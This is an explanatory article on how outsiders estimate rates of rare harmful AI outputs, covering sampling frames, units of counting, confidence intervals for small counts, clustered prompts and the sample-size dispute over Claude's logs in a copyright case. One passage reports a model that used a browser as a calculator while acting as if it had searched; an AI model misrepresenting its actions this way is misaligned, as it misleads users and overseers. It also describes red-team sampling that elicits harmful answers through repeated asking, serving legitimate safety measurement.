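# Estimating Rare Harmful AI Outputs from Outside: Confidence Intervals, Denominators and Disclosure

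## What an outside estimate measures

The developers of chatbots and image generators hold the records of what their systems produce. Watchdog groups, journalists, academics, litigants and government evaluation bodies mostly lack these records, but they often want to know how frequently a system gives harmful outputs, such as instructions for self-harm or sexualized images of real people. They estimate this by obtaining some of the outputs, deciding which are harmful, and using that sample to infer a rate or a total for the whole system. Most of the tools come from survey statistics. AI adds some difficulties, chiefly that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt and that another model often labels the outputs.

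### From 20 outputs to 4,000

In an invented audit, a watchdog obtains a log of 2 million chatbot responses from one month. It draws 10,000 at random, and its reviewers judge 20 harmful. That is 0.2% of the sample, and 0.2% of 2 million is 4,000, so the watchdog announces that the chatbot gave 4,000 harmful responses that month.

The arithmetic is correct. Each sampled response represents 200 in the log, a multiplier that Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* calls the design weight. But the watchdog made several decisions to arrive at 4,000, and each could introduce an error.

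An outside estimate depends on a definition of harm, and changing that definition can move the result more than sampling error can. *One note in three* (2026) is an outside audit of three AI medical scribes, programs that write up a clinician's notes from a consultation. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when the auditors changed only the review standard.

The watchdog also had to decide which outputs its claim was about. These outputs are the target population, which here might be everything the chatbot said to anyone that month. The auditors draw their sample from a list called the sampling frame, in this case the log. The frame seldom matches the target population. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a list of telephone numbers, which leaves out every household without a telephone, and warns that survey results apply only to the population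 the survey really covered. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines undercoverage as units missing from the frame and overcoverage as units that should not be on it, such as duplicates.

Even developers estimate rates from only part of their traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from OpenAI's ChatGPT. For most of their experiments, they excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and traffic through the API (which other software uses to send prompts to a model). They also used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

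A gap in the frame can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose the watchdog's target population is 2 million responses, but the log holds only 1.6 million of them because 400,000 went out through other companies' apps. If 0.2% of the logged responses and 2% of the missing ones are harmful, the true total is 3,200 plus 8,000, or 11,200. The watchdog could not discover the missing 8,000 by drawing a bigger sample from the same log.

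Statistics Canada defines a simple random sample as one in which every unit has an equal chance of selection. The first 10,000 lines of a log are not a simple random sample, and neither are 10,000 responses found by keyword search. The share of harmful responses in a simple random sample estimates the prevalence, which is the true share of the population that is harmful under the stated definition.

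The reviewers also make mistakes when they label the sample. If they flag one in every thousand harmless responses as harmful, about ten of the watchdog's 20 cases are false alarms.

Finally, the watchdog multiplies its estimated rate of harm by the denominator, which is the total number of outputs, conversations or users. An auditor with a complete log can count this total, but many outsiders have to take it from a press statement or guess it. The estimated number of harmful cases rises in proportion to the total used. At a rate of 0.2%, 1.5 million responses would give 3,000 harmful ones, and 3 million would give 6,000.

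### What the confidence interval covers

A careful watchdog would publish a range along with its estimate of 4,000 harmful responses. For 20 harmful responses in a simple random sample of 10,000, a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%, or roughly 2,400 to 6,200 harmful responses in the log.

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the range of 2,400 to 6,200. If the watchdog drew many samples of 10,000 from the same log and computed a range from each in the same way, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true number. The published range either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) lists as a common fallacy the belief that the true number has a 95% chance of lying within a particular published range. To assign a probability to that range, a statistician has to add assumptions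 about which rates were plausible before the audit began.

A 95% interval also does not have a 95% chance of containing a second audit's estimate. Under ideal conditions, with two independent studies of equal precision, Greenland and colleagues put that chance at 83%. So two flawless audits of the same log will disagree in this sense about one time in six, and the disagreement alone doesn't mean either team made a mistake.

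The larger limitation is that the interval covers only random sampling error, the chance variation in which 10,000 responses the watchdog drew. It does not account for the missing app traffic, the reviewers' false alarms or the disputed definition of harm. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, restricts the margin of sampling error to samples in which every participant had a known, non-zero chance of inclusion. It adds that nobody can quantify a poll's total error, because faults in the questions or the interviewing cannot be measured.

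That is a little too pessimistic for AI audits, because auditors can easily rerun some of the steps. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges label 141 model responses to prompts from a safety benchmark under varied instructions. The choice of judge alone accounted for 44% of the variance in the result. Across a safety task and a political one, the usual standard errors (which set an interval's width) were 53% to 70% too small, so a fair interval would have been two to three times as wide. More data makes this worse, because the usual interval narrows as the sample grows while the judge's bias stays the same size, leaving a tight interval around a wrong number. Messing's method measures only how much judges differ, so to find an error that all three share, auditors need answers they already know to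 be correct.

### Responses, conversations, users and prompts

If an auditor reports harm "0.2% of the time," the figure could be the share of responses that were harmful, of conversations with at least one harmful response, or of users who received one. These three rates can differ widely in the same log.

In a hypothetical sample, 100 users each hold five conversations, with four responses in each. One user pushes for harmful material in four conversations and gets it in all 16 responses. Four other users each get one harmful response.

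| Unit of counting | All 100 users | Without the one heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 4 of 1,980 (0.2%) |
| Conversations | 8 of 500 (1.6%) | 4 of 495 (0.8%) |
| Users | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 4 of 99 (4.0%) |

The company could truthfully report 1% and a critic 5%. Readers need the rate per response to know how much harmful material is in circulation, and the rate per user to know how many people the chatbot exposed to it. The rate per user barely changes when the heavy user leaves. Conversations are the natural unit for harm that builds up gradually because, as OpenAI has noted, signs of risk can be spread across messages that look ordinary one at a time.

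OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates per user and per message. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure apparent distress or attachment, not harmful outputs, but the gap between the user and message rates arises in the same way.

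The unit also matters when auditors sample users but count responses. If they pick ten of the 100 users at random and read all their responses, they have a 90% chance of missing the heavy user and estimating a rate of about 0.2%, and a 10% chance of including that user and estimating about 8%. The true rate per response is 1%, and hardly any sample drawn this way gives an estimate near it. A simple random sample of individual responses avoids the problem.

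An auditor can also estimate a rate per prompt, by holding the prompt fixed and measuring how often the model responds harmfully over many tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When they took one response per request, choosing the model's most likely next word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 responses per request with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The 1.6% figure is close to what a user who asks once might see, while the 74% figure matters more if someone is willing to keep asking.

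### Test rates and deployment rates

The requests in that experiment came from a benchmark of harmful questions, which aren't typical of what ordinary users send. A rate measured on prompts that an auditor chose or wrote is a test rate, while the deployment rate is the share of responses in real use that are harmful. Treating a test rate as a deployment rate is probably the easiest way to produce an alarming but worthless estimate of total harmful responses.

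In the same 2025 publication, OpenAI reported that its new model gave compliant answers in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, and fell short in the other 9%. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." It estimated that only about 0.05% of real messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Multiplying the 9% by ChatGPT's total traffic would therefore give a meaningless number.

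Williams and colleagues used production data to check whether test rates at least show if a new model is better or worse than the last one. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. Regenerating responses to a random sample of real conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. The researchers were testing their own employer's method, but they also published its worst miss. They predicted that a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

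The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and says the two need separate calculations. An auditor who reports that 12 of 200 prompts drew harmful answers has measured the model's performance on those 200 prompts. A claim about "prompts like these" has a wider margin of error. The rate of harmful answers in real use is a third quantity, and estimating it requires some link to real traffic.

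### What outsiders can get at

Which rate an outsider can estimate depends mostly on the kind of access.

Public posts are the easiest to obtain. Some chatbots reply publicly on social networks, and users post screenshots of private conversations with others. A researcher can sample these posts and estimate how many are harmful, and can often count accounts too, because posts show account names. For a system that publishes its outputs automatically, this estimate may come close to a deployment rate for the public part of its use. Screenshots are much weaker evidence because people share what shocks or amuses them. They can prove that a failure happens, but not how often.

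With a chat interface or an API, the outsider sends prompts and records the answers. This produces test rates, including rates per prompt, and no deployment rate unless the prompts come from a good record of real use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that limits on the number of queries may keep testers of a released product from reaching statistically significant results, and that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do. (For an auditor who wants to know what users actually see, the safeguards belong in the measurement.)

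In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over its logs of real use. A random sample of those logs supports an estimate of the deployment rate, but only for the products, dates and users the order covers, and only for logs the company had not already deleted. A per-user rate also requires logs that still show which conversations belong to the same person.

Developers also grant privileged access to chosen evaluators. Charnock and colleagues sort this access by depth: black-box (prompts in, answers out), grey-box (a partial view of the model's internal workings) and white-box (a full view). They also list background information a developer might share, such as training data and internal test results. Deeper access makes tests better, but neither list includes records of real use, and even an evaluator with a full view of the model's internals cannot tell what people ask it. To estimate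 a deployment rate, the evaluator needs a sample of traffic from the developer, or the developer has to run the measurement.

WildChat offers a partial way around this. It is a public collection of conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models regenerate the last response, and compared the resulting rates with those in real use. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they started from OpenAI's own recent traffic. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an estimate off by a factor of 2.4 would be about 24 or about 4 in 100,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but far too rough to support a headline total. They also tested the method only on OpenAI's models, whose users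 probably resemble WildChat's more than another company's would.

### Why rarity matters

An AI system can produce harmful outputs regularly even at a rate people would ignore in everyday life. Angell and colleagues calculate that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million rate of harmful outputs means about one a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. At a billion queries a day, the average is 1,000 harmful outputs.

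A sample can also easily miss harmful outputs this rare. The watchdog's 10,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of including one, so nearly all such audits would find nothing, even though the system was producing a harmful output on most days.

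## Confidence intervals when harmful outputs are few or absent

An audit of a rare harm often finds two or three harmful outputs, or none. The first confidence interval that most textbooks teach fails when counts are this low.

### Why the normal interval fails

The textbook interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the harmful share of the sample and n is the sample size. It assumes that sample shares scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve.

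For 2 harmful responses in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval based on the normal approximation runs from −0.08% to 0.48%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. If the true rate were 0.6%, a sample of 1,000 would still contain two or fewer harmful responses about 6% of the time, so the data don't rule that rate out. The exact 95% interval, which uses the binomial distribution of the count, runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%.

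When a sample contains no harmful responses, p̂ is zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated the effect on coverage. For 600 observations and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time, because about 55% of such samples contain no events. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, coverage falls to 6%.

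Normal intervals came into language model testing as an improvement on reporting no interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that developers bolded the highest score without necessarily testing whether the lead was more than noise. He recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. That works well for a model that gets 65% of 5,000 questions right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, replied that many evaluations are much smaller. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so few cases involved rare events, and the small shortfall is weak evidence of how the intervals perform for rare outputs.

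### The rule of three

A clean sample does limit how high the rate can be. If each response independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 0 harmful responses in 1,000, the upper bound is about 0.3%. If the 1,000 were sampled from a log of 2 million responses, this result is compatible with up to about 6,000 harmful responses in the log.

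The rule comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no adverse events does not show that the risk is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57% after 520 prompts and 0.14% after 2,100. Kaur also calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get through 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time.

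The rule of three is slightly loose in small samples, and an auditor can solve the equation directly instead. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) did this for an automated evaluator that raised no false alarms on 20 components, and got an upper bound of 13.9% rather than the 15% given by the rule of three. The evaluator passed because the study had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, but a false-alarm rate below 20% is a much weaker finding than "no false alarms" would suggest.

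These bounds are one-sided, so the entire 5% risk of error is that the upper limit is too low. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk at each end, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.025 and the upper limit rises to about 3.7/n, or 0.37% for 1,000 outputs with none harmful. A one-sided bound suits a claim that the rate is "no more than" some figure. The auditor should choose between the two before seeing the data. Reporting 3/n when the sample contains no harmful outputs and a two-sided interval otherwise reduces coverage to about 94% at some true rates.

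### Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Jeffreys

Three intervals are common replacements for the normal one, and standard statistical software computes all of them.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the exact interval mentioned above. For x harmful outputs in n, its lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is usually higher, so the interval is wider than necessary.

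The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed share. It contains every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving that condition gives, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics. It spans the middle 95% of the beta distribution (a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, leaving 2.5% of the probability at each end. When x is zero, statisticians conventionally set the lower limit to zero.

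| 95% two-sided interval | 2 harmful in 1,000 | 0 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.02% to 0.72% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Wilson | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0% to 0.38% |
| Jeffreys | 0.04% to 0.64% | 0% to 0.25% |

McGrath and Burke compared the coverage of confidence intervals at a true rate of one in a million, using samples expected to contain between 7.5 and 14 events. Clopper-Pearson covered the true rate 96% to 98% of the time, Wilson 94% to 96%, and the normal interval 89% to 95%. They rated Wilson best overall because it reached acceptable coverage and precision with the smallest samples. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative.

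The Wilson interval works well with ten harmful outputs but less well with one or two, because its lower limit is then too high. Suppose the true rate is 0.017% and an auditor draws 1,000 responses. About 84% of such samples contain no harmful response, and their intervals include the true rate. A sample with one harmful response has a Wilson lower limit of 0.018%, just above the true rate, so coverage is only 84%. The Jeffreys interval's coverage can drop to about 90% in similar cases. An auditor who has fewer than about five harmful outputs, or who expects a company's lawyers to contest the lower limit, should probably use Clopper-Pearson and accept a wider interval. With 20 harmful outputs in 10,000, the choice of interval barely matters.

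### What a Bayesian prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which rates were plausible before the audit. The usual choice here is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which acts roughly as if the auditor had already seen *a* harmful outputs and *b* harmless ones. If the audit finds *x* harmful outputs in a sample of *n*, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). The auditor can then say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below some limit, which an ordinary confidence interval does not allow.

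After a clean sample, that limit depends heavily on the prior. All four rows below use the same data, 0 harmful responses in 1,000.

| Prior | Average rate before the audit | 95% upper limit after it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.19% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 4,999) | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Pessimistic, Beta(5, 995) | 0.5% | 0.46% |

The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which is unrealistic for a chatbot, but it nearly reproduces the rule of three. The optimistic prior counts for about 5,000 observations against the audit's 1,000, so its upper bound of 0.05% comes mostly from the prior. That prior might be reasonable if the observations came from an earlier audit of a very similar model, but a company's general confidence in its product would not justify it. The priors disagree less when the audit finds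 harmful outputs. With 20 in 10,000, switching between the uniform and Jeffreys priors moves either end of a 95% interval by less than 5%.

An auditor can also leave the prior to the reader and report how far the result should shift anyone's beliefs. Kaur does this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the ratio for a true rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05% is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, that probability would fall to about 7%. A benchmark of this size can therefore give good evidence against a fairly common harm but almost none against a rare one.

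### A lower limit above zero

When a sample contains no harmful outputs, the lower confidence limit on their rate is zero, however large the sample is. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found a way to raise that limit by calculation, for one fixed prompt at a time.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. The possible responses form a branching tree that is far too large to search completely. The researchers' program uses patterns in the model's internal activity to find branches likely to turn harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Since these are only some of the harmful responses, their sum cannot exceed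 the true probability of a harmful response. The sum is therefore certain to be a valid lower limit, as long as the judge labels outputs correctly, whereas a limit estimated from samples holds only with a stated confidence.

The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank and gave each estimation method a budget of 1,000 tokens. At one setting, ordinary sampling found no harmful outputs, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 10%. The tree search gave a lower limit of 1.34 in a million. For a request to Microsoft's Phi-4 for explosive ingredients, the highest lower limit was about 3 in 100 trillion.

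The method proves that harmful answers are possible but leaves their rate very uncertain. For the bank robbery prompt, the rate could be anywhere from about one in 750,000 to one in ten. The upper limit is high because a budget of a thousand tokens allows only about 35 sampled responses to that prompt. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and internal activity, which an outsider with only a chat window cannot see.

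### Many answers to a few prompts

Repeated answers to one prompt can be treated as independent draws when estimating the rate for that prompt alone, but they are much less informative about prompts in general. Suppose an auditor writes 13 prompts, collects about 31 responses to each, and finds all 400 or so harmless. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75%, which is valid for the average rate across those 13 prompts. That bound is much too low for other prompts of the same kind, because a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again.

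The standard measure of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes due to differences between prompts. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 101 |
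| 0.5 | 15.9 | 25 |
| 1 | 30.8 | 13 |

At ρ = 0.5, the 400 responses carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the standard error is four times what a naive calculation gives. At ρ = 1, each prompt produces either all harmful or all harmless responses, so the auditor has only 13 independent observations. If none of the 13 is harmful, the upper bound is 21%.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials and the design effect is only an approximation for variances. In the example with ρ = 0.5, this shortcut gives an upper bound of 11%. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution, gives about 5.7%. Both are far above 0.75%, but they differ from each other by a factor of two. Kaur recommends publishing the exact interval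 on the raw counts along with one from a model that accounts for the clustering.

The auditor also needs a value for ρ, and a clean sample can't provide one because its outcomes do not vary. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier data can supply it. Qiu compared sets of 100 math problems generated from 100 templates with sets of 100 generated from only 10. With fewer templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates from the same test, a common correction, raised coverage to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Widening the intervals with a ρ estimated from other questions raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets that reused templates.

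Borrowing a ρ has its own risks. Qiu's estimate was 0.74 for the math templates and only 0.037 for programming tasks grouped by software project. The correction also fell short when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where coverage was 76% with ten templates. Auditors who count prompts that produce at least one harmful answer have a similar measure, so they should be especially cautious. (Qiu studied correct answers, and nobody should assume that harmful ones cluster to the same degree.)

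Miller warned against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. He recommended averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. For questions that share a reading passage, he used clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within each group. On one benchmark, these were three times as large as standard errors that assume independence. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were still too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

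Clustered results can be hard to interpret, as a model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 shows. Kaur recounts that Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per response cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

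### Mixed models

An estimate can describe 13 particular prompts or all prompts like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice. It compares ways of calculating performance on a benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) and on all similar questions (generalized accuracy), using 22 leading language models and three benchmarks.

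The common method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. NIST reports that the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, because the method treats the questions as a random sample even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across the wider population of questions.

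The researchers' alternative is a generalized linear mixed model. Its basic form treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the tested model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution. Fitting all the results together gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two tasks where a group of models averaged about 83%, the models answered each data-table question more consistently than each logical-fallacy question, but their performance varied more between table questions than between fallacy questions.

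Safety researchers use the same approach. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted mixed models with a separate baseline for each prompt, because it tested chatbots repeatedly on the same prompts under different conditions. But three harmful outputs contain almost no information about how much prompts differ, so the estimate depends largely on the bell curve assumed for those differences. NIST's demonstration used questions that models often get right, so its gains in precision may not carry over to rare harms.

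### Stopping when something turns up

All the intervals so far assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Suppose instead that a journalist prompts a chatbot until it gives a harmful answer, gets one on the 250th try, and reports a rate of 1 in 250. If the true rate is p, the average rate reported this way is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p). For a true rate of 0.1%, that average is 0.69%, nearly seven times the true rate.

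Stopping at the first failure affects some interval formulas more than others. For a rare harm, the Wilson interval then contains the true rate only about 83% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval still contains it at least 95% of the time, though it is wider than necessary. If the first failure comes on the 250th try, a 95% interval designed for this stopping rule runs from 0.01% to 1.5%, so the journalist knows the failure can happen but has learned little about its rate.

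Checking the interval repeatedly and stopping when it looks convincing raises the chance that it excludes the true value. With roughly normal data and ten equally spaced checks, a 95% interval has about a 19% chance of excluding the true value at least once.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. The auditor can then check the results after every response and stop at any time. One way to build the sequence is to divide the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6 × 0.05/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to 5%.

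This simple version is nearly useless for rare harms. After 1,000 harmless responses, its upper limit is 9.5%. A tighter formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 5.5%, but it would take about 370,000 harmless responses to bring that limit down to 0.3%, which the rule of three gives after 1,000. Both formulas rely on an inequality that allows for the variance of a 50% rate, which is far greater than that of a rare event.

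Likelihood methods do much better. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares each candidate rate with a running estimate that uses only earlier observations, and rejects candidates that predicted the data much worse. A basic version gives an upper limit of 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n) after n harmless responses. For 1,000 responses, that is about 1%, roughly three times the fixed-sample bound, which seems reasonable in exchange for being free to stop at any point. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce this loss of precision by using older models' results to choose which questions to ask next.

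### Reporting the worst category

An auditor who tests many kinds of harm and publicizes the worst result creates a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot has a true harm rate of 1% in each of 20 categories, and the auditor runs 200 prompts per category. Each category would average two harmful answers, but the worst category has a 65% chance of having five or more, a rate of at least 2.5%. There is also a 28% chance that at least one category has six or more, which would put its whole 95% Clopper-Pearson interval above the true rate.

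The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error allowance by the number of categories. With 20 categories, each needs a 99.75% interval. For 6 harmful answers in 200, the lower limit then falls from 1.1% to about 0.6%, so the interval no longer excludes the true rate. If the auditor wants all 20 one-sided bounds to hold together, the rule of three's upper bound for a category with no harmful answers rises from about 3/n to about 6/n.

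Corrections matter most when the counts are small. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots adapt to a user's state, had human raters check responses for safety failures. They found failures in 6 of 72 responses with one set of instructions and 1 of 72 without it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.116, the probability of a gap at least this large if the instructions made no difference. Holm's correction, a less conservative version of Bonferroni's, raises the p-value to 0.579 to account for the study's other safety comparisons. The study reports the sixfold difference only as a hypothesis for later work.

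With dozens of comparisons, Bonferroni and Holm can miss real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applied it to its main tests and labelled the rest exploratory. These methods work only if the auditor counts every category tested, including those that produced nothing worth reporting.

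## How large a random sample must be: the dispute over Claude's logs

Before drawing a sample, an auditor has to decide how precise the estimate should be and then calculate how many outputs to draw. In 2025, music publishers and Anthropic argued over this calculation in a federal copyright case. They wanted to measure how often users asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for song lyrics. Such a request isn't a harmful output, and the parties disagreed about whether Claude's answers broke the law, but the same statistics apply to any rare event.

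### From margin to sample size

The normal interval extends Z × √(p(1 − p)/n) on each side of the estimate, where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The relative margin of error, E, is that half-width divided by the rate p. Setting the half-width equal to E × p and solving for n gives:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (pE²)

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the auditor wants a margin of 20% (an interval from about 0.08% to 0.12%), the formula gives a sample size of about 96,000 outputs.

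Multiplying both sides by p gives the expected number of events in the sample, np, which is about 3.84/E² for a rare event. This number does not depend on the rate, so a given relative margin requires about the same number of events however rare they are.

| Relative margin of error | Expected events needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 25% | 61 |
| 10% | 384 |
| 5% | 1,537 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many events, and so four times as many records.

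Pollsters usually state an absolute margin, such as plus or minus three percentage points, which can mislead when the event is rare. For a rate of 0.006%, even a margin of 0.01 percentage points is larger than the rate itself. Achieving that margin takes only about 23,000 records, which would contain one or two events on average, and the resulting interval would run from below zero to 0.016%.

The fraction of the population sampled hardly affects the margin of error. Sampling without replacement multiplies the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population size and n is the sample size. For 5 million records out of 500 million, this factor is 0.995. Anthropic made this point to the court, but also cited earlier cases in which judges had approved samples of 5% of a population of 43,000 and 15% of one of 13,000. Both samples come to about 2,000. That is plenty for a common event, but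 if an event occurs at a rate of 0.006%, a sample of 2,000 has only about a one in nine chance of containing even one case.

### Three proposals for one set of logs

Concord Music Group and other publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them for users. The logs at issue ran from September 22, 2023 to March 22, 2024. In *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California told Anthropic to produce a sample, because searching all the logs was burdensome and in some respects technically infeasible. The court left the sample size to the parties, who could not agree.

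Anthropic offered 1 million records, each consisting of a prompt and Claude's answer. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at the company, defended this number in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal* (2025). With 95% confidence, an assumed prevalence of 0.006% and a relative margin of error of 25%, the sample-size formula gives 1,024,365 records. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers kept the confidence level and accepted the 0.006% for the sake of argument, but wanted a 5% margin, which they calculated would require 24.5 million records. In *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the court settled on 5 million.

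| Proposal | Records | Relative margin | Expected lyric requests | 95% interval if the sample contains that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 million | 25% | 60 | 0.0046% to 0.0077% |
| Court | 5 million | 11.3% | 300 | 0.0053% to 0.0067% |
| Publishers | 24.5 million | 5% | 1,470 | 0.0057% to 0.0063% |

The publishers' number is slightly lower than the 25.6 million records that the simple formula requires at a 5% margin. A finite-population correction would explain the gap, because sampling a noticeable share of the logs slightly reduces the uncertainty. The corrected size is n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), where n is the uncorrected size and N is the total number of records. It equals 24.5 million if N is about 566 million, which is consistent with the "hundreds of millions" in Chen's declaration. The exact total is under seal, so outsiders can't confirm the explanation.

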